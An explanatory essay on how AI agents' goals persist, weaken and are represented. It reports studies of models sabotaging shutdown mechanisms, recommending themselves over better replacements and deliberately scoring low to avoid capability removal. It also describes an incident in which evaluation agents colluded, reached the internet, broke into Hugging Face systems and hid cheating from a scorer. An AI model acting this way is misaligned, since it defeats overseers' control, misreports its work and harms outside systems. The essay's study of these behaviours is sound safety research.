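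The tasks also gave models little reason to pursue anything else. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives were reasonably well specified for these tasks, and warn that bias might dominate where objectives are less well specified. The o3 versions that increasingly followed the grader's preferences, described earlier, failed in a consistent direction.

High variance in an agent's results can come from evenly matched incentives as well as from low choice precision. In the simple model of choice, an agent whose goal and best alternative are equally attractive gets results that vary as much as those of an agent that chooses at random, even though a small change in incentives would make it reliable.

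A steady habit can also produce varied results. An agent that always measures each block exactly once will build different towers from one run to the next, because the readings are noisy. In the example with blocks of 9.0 and 9.5 cm, it would choose wrongly in about a third of runs, and averaging over many runs would usually reveal the right choice. The agent's towers make it look erratic, but counting its measurements would show that its effort is consistently low. In the experiments by Everitt and colleagues, every model took fewer measurements once measuring became part of a larger task.

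## How do other incentives strengthen or weaken a goal?

An agent may work steadily towards its declared goal partly because another incentive favours the same actions. Suppose a coding agent is disposed both to fix the bug a user described and to win the user's approval. As long as the user is watching and wants the bug fixed, both dispositions favour fixing it. Someone judging the agent by its work could easily attribute all of the agent's persistence to the declared goal.

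### How approval can make a weak goal look strong

In the simple model of choice, suppose choice precision is 1 and the best alternative is worth 0. The declared goal has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of 2, with one unit of each at stake at every step. When approval supports the goal, the pull towards continuing is 1 + 2 = 3, and the agent continues with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95. When nobody is there to approve, the pull is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. When the user would rather the agent did something else, the pull is 1 − 2 = −1 and the probability is about 0.27.

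Agents with quite different weights can look the same while approval supports the goal.

| Weights | Approval supports the goal | Approval absent | Approval opposes the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, approval 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Goal 3, approval 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Goal 0, approval 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

An observer who only saw approval supporting the goal couldn't tell these agents apart, no matter how long the record was. A few choices in which approval opposes the goal would be much more informative. Given five such choices, an agent that cares only about the goal would continue every time in about 78% of trials, while the agent with weights of 1 and 2 would do so in about one trial in 700.

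Training mostly resembles the first column of results, because a good score and the declared goal usually go together. Success in training therefore reflects the combined weight of both. In use, the grader is gone, and a user might not check the work or might praise a quick answer over a careful one. The agent with a weight of 1 on its goal and 2 on approval has about a 62% chance of completing ten steps without leaving its goal when approval supports it, but a 4% chance when approval is absent. The drop comes entirely from the loss of approval, since the weight on the goal is 1 in both cases.

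*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) describes an experiment with this structure. The researchers reward a model for answering in a certain format, then ask for either that format or a different one, so the trained preference supports the request in some tests and opposes it in others. They read each answer with a program written for the requested format and measure the preference as the difference in accuracy between the two requests. A model that scored 80% with one format and 65% with the other would have a preference of 15 points. Tests that used only the rewarded format would not reveal this difference.

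Adding the weights together is a simplification. Jaipersaud and Creager found that the importance of a goal and the severity of a harm had additive effects on one model's choices, but approval might work differently because it can also be evidence about what the user meant. If a user disapproves and the agent changes course, the agent may be correcting a misunderstanding rather than giving up the goal to gain approval.

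### Support, conflict and cost

An agent whose declared goal is to keep a shop's website online may also seek the owner's approval. If the owner likes the site to be online, seeking approval supports the goal, but only as long as the owner cares and is likely to notice if the site goes down.

If the agent seeks higher sales and the site brings in sales, the goal of keeping the site online has instrumental support. This support can disappear even while the owner is watching, because it depends on what the agent believes the site contributes. If most customers start ordering by phone, for example, an agent that cares only about sales has much less reason to keep the site running.

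An incentive conflicts with a goal when it favours a different action. For example, the owner might ask for a new feature that would take the site down for a day. The emails in the hedge-fund experiments created such conflicts, partly by appealing to the agent's disposition to be helpful.

An agent can also give up on a goal because it takes too much time or effort, even if nothing else attracts it. If checking the site takes 20 steps, an agent trained to finish quickly may skip the check. Required effort and conflicting incentives both raise c in the formula, but they need different remedies. Shortening the check should help when the problem is effort, but would do little for an agent that skips the check because the owner dislikes seeing warnings.

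### When a goal has served its purpose

A simple expression describes how much instrumental support a goal receives:

instrumental support = v(p₁ − p₀)

Here v is the value the agent places on its further goal, p₁ is the chance of achieving it if the agent continues with the declared one, and p₀ is the chance if the agent stops. With v = 4, p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.4, the support is 2, the same as approval provided above. If the declared goal also has its own weight of 1, the agent continues with probability 0.95.

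Once the agent has achieved its further goal, p₁ and p₀ are both 1 and the support is zero. If the further goal becomes impossible, both are 0 and the support is also zero. In either case the probability of continuing falls to 0.73, or to 0.50 if the declared goal had no weight of its own. Support also shrinks when the agent finds another way to achieve the further goal. If this raises p₀ from 0.4 to 0.8, the support falls to 0.4 and the probability of continuing falls to about 0.80.

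This describes an agent that keeps track of why it pursues each goal, which trained agents don't always do. As described earlier, gpt-oss-20b sometimes picked up a key that no longer opened anything, and agents in the hedge fund often kept shares that had served their purpose. In the hedge fund, the leftover influence came from the context, not from a lasting change in the agent.

Training could produce a lasting change in an agent's goals. In a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to better stacking. Carlsmith doubts that the altruist's values would survive, even though they already motivate stacking bricks as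 well as possible. After so long, the altruist might love good brickwork for its own sake and be revolted by a badly laid brick.

The argument for unchanged values assumes that what an agent wants is fully separate from how well it pursues it. If the same habits of attention contribute to both, training can't improve the skill without affecting the motive. Carlsmith gives a milder example in which a similar machine is attached to an animal-rights activist who works on a factory farm to earn money for donations. The activist may become less sensitive to the animals nearby but still donate the money.

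An agent may pursue a declared goal as a means to a further goal, and that further goal can change during training. Carlsmith, crediting Katja Grace, considers an AI system that performs well in training because it wants to make paperclips later. A system that wanted to make staples later would perform equally well for the same reason, so the reward does nothing to preserve the preference for paperclips. The agent's support for the declared goal could therefore stay strong throughout training even as its further goal changes.

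These thought experiments don't show how quickly such changes happen in real networks, but they suggest that an agent's original reason for pursuing a goal is a poor predictor of when it will stop. For example, an altruist who has learned to love stacking bricks might continue after the money arrives.

### Experiments that vary incentives separately

Researchers can find out which incentive drives an action by adding or removing one while leaving the others unchanged. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues did this with two incentives that might lead an agent to harm the organisation it worked for: a conflict between its assigned goal and the organisation's plans, and a threat to replace it. An agent can then be tested with both incentives, either one alone, or neither. If harmful acts occur under the threat alone, the goal conflict can't be the whole explanation.

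A threat of replacement endangers the agent itself, and it may also endanger the assigned goal, since an agent that no longer runs can't pursue anything. These two threats can be separated only if the replacement would reliably pursue the same goal. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point to further problems with reading the results as self-preservation. The 16 models did act to preserve themselves, but they sometimes justified this by their value to the organisation. The scenarios also made the harmful action the only way to protect the goal, so a model might have treated the situation as a problem to solve.

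Uuk and colleagues rate this experiment's evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", their label for positive evidence with significant limitations. The rating doesn't estimate how likely a model is to preserve itself. They also note that Lynch and colleagues thought their artificial scenarios might underestimate how often this behaviour occurs in practice.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, ran a larger test with 400 simulated workplace scenarios. Each gave the agent a short, ordinary task that it could complete honestly. Some versions added a long-term goal to the instructions, such as making sure the agent stayed in use, and others added pressure, such as a warning that the agent would be replaced if it failed. The researchers used another model to judge whether the agent had covertly pursued a goal that conflicted with its task.

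With neither a long-term goal nor pressure, the judge found such behaviour in 22–32% of runs, depending on the model. Pressure alone raised the rate by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal alone raised it to 81% for Qwen3-8B, 79% for Qwen3-32B, 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74% for o1, and adding pressure as well made little further difference. The risk of replacement therefore seems to have been a weak incentive for these models, most of which are no longer current.

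The large effect of the long-term goal is harder to interpret. The goal was part of the instructions, so an agent that pursued it was in one sense obeying. Ruan and colleagues also kept only scenarios in which at least one model misbehaved when given both a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it, which favours scenarios where the goal has an effect. The absolute rates of misbehaviour are doubtful too. When people checked a sample of the judge's decisions, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and its recall was 100%. Those figures can occur together only if the judge labelled every run in the sample as misbehaviour, so the check didn't show that the judge could recognise a run without misbehaviour.

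*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to keep the goal fixed and change only whose survival is at stake. A model sees performance figures for a system in use and a possible replacement, and recommends one of them. In one version the model is the system in use, and in the other it is the replacement. An unbiased model recommends the same system in both versions. The measure of bias is how often a model recommends itself in both.

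The bias was strongest when the replacement performed less than 2% better. This fits the simple model of choice, because picking the worse system sacrifices little of the declared goal when the two are nearly equal. Suppose each percentage point of improvement is worth 1 to the agent and keeping its own place is worth 1.5. The agent would then tend to resist a replacement that is 1 point better and accept one that is 5 points better. But a reversal doesn't establish a wish to survive, since a model asked to play a replacement seeking installation might argue for itself because the role requires it.

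A model can try to prevent a shutdown for reasons other than self-interest. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying a human tendency to protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, an experiment that threatens both a model and other models would combine two incentives, self-preservation and the protection of others.

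### Did agents resist shutdown in order to survive?

The best-known dispute about self-preservation began with an experiment by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. An agent was working through maths problems when it learned that requesting the next one would cause it to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often.

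Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The agent had instructions to solve the problems and, in some versions, to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected that it was unclear to the agent which instruction took priority. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version below.

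| What the agent knew | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after it has finished the problems | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early, so the low figure in the first row doesn't mean that 93% of runs involved sabotage. When the agent had advance warning but still failed to comply, it always wrote that it needed to complete its task or at least avoid losing its work.

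The researchers also gave o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the clarified instructions and the version with a late shutdown. Both models complied in all 500 runs of each version. A true failure rate of up to about 0.6% could still produce no failures in 500 runs, so a rare tendency to resist could have gone unnoticed.

The late shutdown is the most informative test of whether the agents wanted to survive. After finishing its work, an agent that valued its own survival would still have a reason to resist, but an agent that wanted to stay on only to finish the problems would not. In the terms used above, p₁ and p₀ become equal once the work is done. The full compliance in that version suggests that staying on was an instrumental goal, which the agents dropped once they had finished the problems.

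The results with clarified instructions are harder to interpret. The clarification might have corrected a misunderstanding about priorities or given the agent a strong new incentive to comply, and both explanations predict 100% compliance. A commenter on the post preferred the second explanation. In that view, the agent recognises that avoiding shutdown helps with its task but cares more about following explicit instructions, which developers can't write for every harmful shortcut. The warning in the second row also seems fairly clear, yet the agent didn't comply immediately in 16% of runs.

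Someone replying to the commenter distinguished narrow from general reasons to avoid shutdown. An agent has a narrow reason if this shutdown would prevent it from finishing its current task, and a general reason if training has disposed it to preserve itself whenever it can. This person argued that narrow reasons and instruction-following explain all of the results, but did not rule out a general tendency toward self-preservation. The commenter answered that the narrow reasoning was already the worrying part, because a more capable agent could apply it to many more situations.

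Both sides accept that these agents were trying to finish their task, and neither claims that they had a strong wish to survive. They disagree about how reassuring this is. Clear instructions can settle which of two declared goals comes first, but they can't remove a learned goal. A test in which shutdown conflicts with something the agent learned to pursue in training would help to show whether agents still comply when instructions can't remove the competing goal.

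Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. In Google DeepMind's version of the experiment, Palisade's wording worked less well than the wording Rajamanoharan and Nanda had chosen. This sensitivity to wording makes a mild preference for survival hard to measure in this setting. The agent also may not have believed the threat. In 89% of the failures that followed a warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

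In March 2026, Gerson and Aditya, working with the same advisers, examined a different sign of self-preservation. They told models that a test would decide whether they could be deployed. The models then read in a document that any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would instead have some of its abilities removed. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model that could score close to 100%, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs.

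Its written reasoning often quoted the line about wanting to know whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. When the researchers removed that line and made other changes to clarify the user's intent, its rate of low scores fell to 4.2%, and o3's fell from 31.6% to zero. Gerson and Aditya concluded that confusion fully explained the low scores. But one of the changes moved the threat into a list of past edits at the end of the document, which may also have made it easier to overlook. The conclusion is less certain for o3 because researchers outside OpenAI can't read its full reasoning.

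### Does success on long tasks require persistent wanting?

In the shutdown experiments, an agent treated a shutdown as an obstacle to its task. Nate Soares, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, has argued that agents will behave this way more as they get better at long tasks. He uses "want" in a purely behavioural sense, meaning that an agent brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program wants to win in this sense because it finds a way to checkmate however its opponent moves.

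Soares argues that the ability to complete long tasks is almost the same thing as the habit of steering back towards a target. An agent building a large piece of software will run into problems that nobody planned for. To finish, it has to notice each problem, find a way around it and return to the same target. If it switched targets after every setback, it would rarely finish anything.

This claim is nearly true by definition, as Soares acknowledges. If wanting just means reaching a target despite obstacles, an agent that reliably does so wants the target. The claim is more informative when used to predict how an agent will behave outside its usual work. For example, an agent that has learned to get past software errors might also try to get past a person who interrupts it, since both are obstacles to its target.

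The argument doesn't establish that the goal an agent pursues persistently will be the declared one. Soares makes the same point with human evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who want good food, warmth and admiration. Those wants reliably led to descendants until people invented contraception. An agent could likewise become very persistent in pursuing various things that accompanied success in training. Better performance on long tasks would then be evidence of persistence, but not of a strong declared goal.

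An agent can also persist without having one lasting goal. It might work stubbornly on whatever a user assigns and stop as soon as the user cancels the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved roughly like this when its instructions were clear. In other systems, much of the persistence comes from software around the model that stores the plan and reminds the model of it. Without that software, a capable model could lose track of its task, so success on long tasks may be a property of the whole system.

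### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI persistently pursued success in an evaluation while disregarding its limits. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many communicated with each other, reached the internet, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

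OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, accounted for roughly 5% of it, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the group.

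Many of the agents that did join had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to exploit wasn't exploitable. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so these tasks separate the motive to do the work from the motive to pass, like the 10 faulty tasks in the earlier example.

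The agents behaved as though passing was the stronger motive. They rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and some tried increasingly risky approaches as they spent more effort. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced similar cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the main model. The concentration on unsolved tasks supports this explanation, although it isn't a controlled comparison. Agents with unsolved tasks probably also worked longer, which gave them more time to find the others.

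A desire to do damage seems to have played little part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they made extensive efforts to hide their cheating from the scorer.

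OpenAI reports that the attack did not improve the evaluation score. The agents had found a way to obtain the hidden strings within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. Understanding the scorer therefore served no purpose from early on, but the agents kept trying because they believed it did. In the expression above, an agent acts on the values of p₁ and p₀ that it believes are correct.

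Confusion about instructions explains less here than in the shutdown experiments. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added "Yet goal solution." Another paused because it judged that it shouldn't harm real systems, until a different agent set a deadline and told it to go ahead. The agents hesitated, so the limits evidently had some weight for them, but other incentives outweighed those limits.

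Those incentives included helping the group. Some agents stopped considering what would help with their own task and began collecting information and access that might be useful to everyone. Others risked failing their own task so that the group could learn more about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this, unless it thought it would fail anyway. The agents may have adopted goals from one another's messages, or an instrumental goal may have replaced the task it was meant to serve. One agent noticed the change and wrote that its original task had been an exploit challenge and that it had "diverged" into work for the swarm.

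The written reasoning makes this incident unusually informative about motives, but the evidence is limited. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days on site, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, which they describe as often unreliable. Nobody has reported rerunning the original agents with a clearer instruction to respect the limits, an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible, or no contact with other agents. Changing these one at a time would help separate a strong drive to pass the evaluation from the influence of other agents and the lack of a permitted way to stop.

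## Does the way a goal is represented change its hold?

In the hedge fund experiment, a long first phase no longer increased drift once the researchers had cleared everything except the instructions from the agent's context. A similar edit couldn't have helped the CoinRun agent, which had no written instructions and ran to the right because of how training had changed its weights. The way to remove a goal may therefore depend on whether it is in the agent's context or its weights.

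### Text, internal state and weights

A goal can be written in the agent's context, as "maximise profit" was. It can also be a pattern in the network's activations, which are the numbers its artificial neurons produce while processing an input. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. A game-playing network, for example, might have a few neurons whose activity marks the square it is heading for. Lastly, a goal can consist of dispositions spread through the weights, with nothing in the network that represents the goal. An agent that moves right whenever it can will reach the right-hand wall without representing the wall.

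| Where the goal is | What would weaken it | What would show that it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | A summary that omits it, or later text that competes with it | Editing only that text changes what the agent pursues |
| Internal state | A missed cue, or new input that overwrites the state | Editing the activations redirects the agent while the text and weights stay the same |
| Dispositions in the weights | Further training, or a situation that doesn't activate them | The behaviour survives a cleared context and changes when someone alters the weights |

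A language model's declared goal usually depends on all of these, because the model turns the words of an instruction into activations and its trained dispositions determine what it does next. The right fix depends on which part has failed. If compaction removes the sentence stating a user's restriction, the agent's disposition to respect restrictions may be intact, and putting the sentence back should fix the problem. If the sentence is still there and the agent ignores it, repeating it will probably help much less.

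### Reading a language model's map of a maze

Much of the evidence about internal states comes from mazes, because researchers can calculate the best move from every square. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 300 mazes drawn as text. The mazes ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open rooms to narrow corridors. The agent saw the whole maze before every move. A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal.

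The agent's share of correct moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The researchers infer that the agent responded to the structure of the task rather than to accidental features of a layout. But this test could miss a habit such as favouring moves to the right, which would help in some mazes and hurt in others, and so might not change the average.

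The agent did respond to one irrelevant feature, the useless key described earlier. In a further version with two equally short paths, one of which had the key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching mazes without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that an association from training was competing with the goal in the prompt. The agent may also have preferred that path for some other reason. Comparing the 67.3% with the share of runs that took the same path when it had no key would help test this.

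The researchers trained probes on the agent's activations to find out what it had registered about each maze. The probes labeled each square as wall, open space, agent or goal, and were right for roughly 70% of squares. On average, they placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions, even in the largest mazes, but were much worse at locating walls.

The researchers then compared the agent's moves with this blurred, decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on that map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate internal maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness. An agent that is wrong about its position by one square can walk into a wall while heading for the goal.

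But the decoded map also makes many correct moves look like mistakes. The paper's averages imply that about 27 of every 1,000 moves in the 7×7 mazes were wrong in the real maze, and 13 of those were right on the decoded map. About 86 other moves were right in the real maze but wrong on the decoded map. In the 15×15 mazes, the decoded map explains about 128 mistakes but makes about 131 correct moves look wrong. An accurate picture of the agent's beliefs should predict its moves better than the real maze does, and the decoded map doesn't. Some wrong moves will also fit a wrong map by luck, because there are only four directions to choose from.

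Arghal and colleagues think the main problem was limiting the probe to one square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions for each, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real maze did. But every added position gives a move another chance to count as right, so the fit would probably have improved anyway. False beliefs about location plausibly explain some of the failures, but 57.9% may be too high an estimate.

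In a follow-up with the same model, Okcu and colleagues found mistakes without any visible false belief. They tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned and separately asked it six questions about its situation. The preferred move changed from right to wrong in 161 cases, and in 66 of those all six answers stayed correct. These cases come from only 46 decisions, and six questions can't cover everything the model might have got wrong.

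Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans, using a probe that predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. The probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. On longer sequences, it did worse after reasoning. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for random guesses. Reasoning seems to have sharpened the model's next decision at the expense of its rough plan for later moves.

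The agent received the whole maze again before each move, so it never had to keep its target or route in an internal state for longer than one decision. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an internal state can hold a goal through a long task. In a variant that hid unexplored parts of the maze but showed the agent its past moves, gpt-oss-20b did badly. It retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends, as did the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking. Both models' written reasoning focused on the current position and rarely mentioned earlier moves.

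### Why readable information may have no effect

A probe can show that activations contain some information, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose a delivery robot's camera records the floor. A probe might read the floor's colour perfectly from the robot's activations, even if the robot behaves the same way on every floor. A powerful enough probe can also compute an answer that the network never computed. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by trying plan probes of different sizes. The largest did not do best overall, which makes it less likely that the probe was solving the mazes itself.

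Failing to detect something with a probe doesn't show that it is absent either. After the model had reasoned, the best plan probe missed its next move about a third of the time. Yet when Okcu and colleagues made the same model choose at the end of its reasoning, in similar mazes, it always chose the move it went on to make. The model had therefore decided by that point, and a probe of this kind can evidently miss the decision.

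A better test is to change the activations and see whether the agent acts differently. Arghal and colleagues recorded activations from a maze in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, then inserted them while the model was processing the original maze. Inserting them at a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Inserting them at every layer at once did change the move, but only at the text describing the maze or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the maze description is close to giving the model a different maze to read, so it confirms that the description affects the move but doesn't locate a separate internal representation of the goal.

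Okcu and colleagues compared edits to activations with edits to text. They added one sentence to the model's unfinished reasoning, asserting that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time when its eventual choice had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

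Edits to the activations had far less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations for up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The researchers chose this location because they could read from it how settled the model's decision was. That is different from which move it had settled on, so an edit elsewhere might work better.

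*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that different edits to a model's activations can produce the same behaviour, so a successful edit doesn't establish that it recreated a state the model normally uses.

In a maze, text was a much more reliable way to control gpt-oss-20b than any internal state the researchers found. An agent like this would be easy to redirect by rewriting its instructions or reasoning, but a stray sentence could mislead it just as easily. It is uncertain whether this holds for the strongest current models, which are far more capable and whose activations outside researchers generally can't edit.

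### Redirecting small game-playing agents

Edits to activations have worked better in a small network trained only on mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the target, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

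The network's choice between the cheese and the corner could be partly predicted from distances in the maze. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at some point. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the length of the walk. Visual closeness seems to have prompted the network to pursue the cheese, whether or not a wall was in the way.

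About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, or grids of neurons laid out like the maze, that were active at the position of the cheese. Setting one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. The edit worked less well for targets far from the network's usual route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also have represented the cheese's position in ways the researchers hadn't found.

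The measured effects are smaller than they may sound. In 13×13 mazes, the network's average probability per step of following the direct path to the target was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. At those rates, it would have about a 1% or 3% chance, respectively, of following a ten-step path without deviating, although it could also reach the target after a detour.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's activations in a maze differed with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner drew the network to that corner, while subtracting it had no effect. The two successful edits also worked when applied together.

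These edits may not have changed the network's goal, since the channels may only carry information about where the cheese is. The network would then go to the wrong square just as a person with the wrong address goes to the wrong house. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The edited network also sometimes ignored the false position, as the unedited network sometimes ignored real cheese. In the simple model of choice, the edits seem to have changed which square counts as progress (g), while the weight on reaching it (w) came from somewhere else.

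*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends this research to an agent with several targets. The agent had not developed specialised channels for choosing among them. Strongly negative activations marked the regions of interest, and these activations became much more positive as the agent collected the targets.

The outcome was different for an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Probes could predict which item this agent would gather or make next, but probes given only the game's observations did about as well. The agent's next target was usually predictable from the situation, so the probes' accuracy was not evidence of a separate internal goal. Edits based on these probes did not make the agent pursue anything else.

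Changing the agent's weights did redirect it. A researcher retrained copies of the agent, rewarding each for something new, such as only killing cows or only making torches. Each time, the researcher transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the agent's 5 million weights were enough for it to match the retrained copy on the new task. Agents that received the weights for two tasks mostly pursued both.

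The transplanted weight values came from new training, so the experiment shows only that a small change is enough to create or strengthen a pursuit. It doesn't establish that the original agent stored its goals in a few weights. To locate an existing goal, someone would have to disable a small set of weights and find that the agent stopped pursuing that goal but kept its other abilities. The researcher suspects that the transplants strengthened immediate reactions, such as approaching any cow in view, rather than giving a general planner a new target. If so, the agent's pursuit of its new goal might depend heavily on having a cow in view.

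### Shard theory

The maze network pursued cheese more readily when the cheese was close. According to shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022, learned values normally depend on the situation in this way, in both people and artificial agents.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the idea, illustrates it with a baby who happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The sugar reinforces whatever his brain was doing just before, so he becomes more likely to reach out the next time he sees a bright red disc. If crying once brought a lollipop within reach, crying can become part of the sequence too. A shard is a computation of this kind, which steers behaviour when certain situations activate it. Large shards combine many small ones. On this view, someone values lollipops if such computations move them towards getting lollipops across some range of situations.

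How much a value affects someone's life then depends both on how hard it pushes when active and on how many situations activate it. A small change to the simple model of choice expresses this:

pull of the goal in situation s = a(s) × w × g

Here a(s) runs from 0, when the situation doesn't activate the goal, to 1, when it activates the goal fully. The earlier version assumed that a(s) was always 1.

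Suppose a coding agent learned to protect personal data from thousands of tasks involving customer databases. In those tasks, a = 1 and w = 5. A second agent learned the same goal from more varied tasks, so its weight is lower (w = 2.5), but a = 1 wherever personal data appears. If b = 1, g = 1 and the competing incentive to finish quickly is c = 1, the first agent protects the data in a database task with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.82. The first agent would therefore rank higher on a test that used only databases.

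Now a user asks each agent to share a spreadsheet of patients' test results. The spreadsheet doesn't resemble a customer database, so a = 0 for the first agent. Its pull towards protecting the data is therefore zero, and its probability of protecting the data falls to 0.27, while the second agent's stays at 0.82. The first agent's probability falls because the situation doesn't activate its goal, not because it has forgotten anything or been offered a larger incentive to share the file.

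Raising the stakes would distinguish an inactive goal from a weak one. If the spreadsheet held data that was twice as sensitive, so that g = 2, the second agent would protect it with probability 0.98, but the first would stay at 0.27. A cue, such as a line saying that the file contains customer records, should help the first agent. If that line fully activates the goal, the probability returns to 0.98 even with g = 1. However, the same improvement would occur if the agent had failed to notice that the file contained personal data. Asking the agent what the file contains could help tell these explanations apart, but the question might itself act as the cue.

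### Control from above

Shard theory resembles conditioning, the form of learning in which an animal comes to repeat whatever has led to a reward. Psychologists have also found that plans and beliefs exert a good deal of control over habits. For example, someone reaching for a carton of juice in the office fridge may stop when they remember that it belongs to a colleague. Goals can also direct attention, so that a person follows a dull lecture although something brighter is in view. People get many of their long-term aims from what others say and do, not from rewards they have received themselves.

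Top-down control would weaken the link between a goal and the situations in which an agent learned it. If the coding agent can apply a general rule about personal data, it may protect the patients' results even if it never trained on a similar file. Language models can do something like this, since a short instruction can direct them in situations their trainers didn't foresee. But people's habits often override their plans, as when they try to diet, and the useless key attracted gpt-oss-20b even though it was instructed to take the shortest route.

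A defender of shard theory could reply that following instructions is itself a shard, one that an unusually wide range of text activates. This fits the facts, but if any general ability can count as a broad shard, the theory no longer predicts that goals will depend on the situation. To make that prediction, it would have to specify in advance which situations activate which shards. *Shard Theory* acknowledges other gaps, such as the theory's poor explanation of how adults can realise years later that an action was a mistake and learn from it without any new reward or punishment. The overview concludes that the theory will probably not work out, but that its competitors are poorly supported too.

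### Are capable agents pushed towards one goal?

An agent whose values depend on the situation can undo its own work. Suppose a purchasing agent prefers a fast supplier whenever a message mentions deadlines and a cheap one whenever a message mentions costs, and pays a £100 fee for each switch. After 50 switches it is back with its original supplier and has lost £5,000. An agent that planned ahead would notice the waste and settle on a consistent policy. Training that scored the agent on total profit would favour the same policy. For reasons like these, some researchers expect more capable agents to act increasingly as though they had a single set of preferences.

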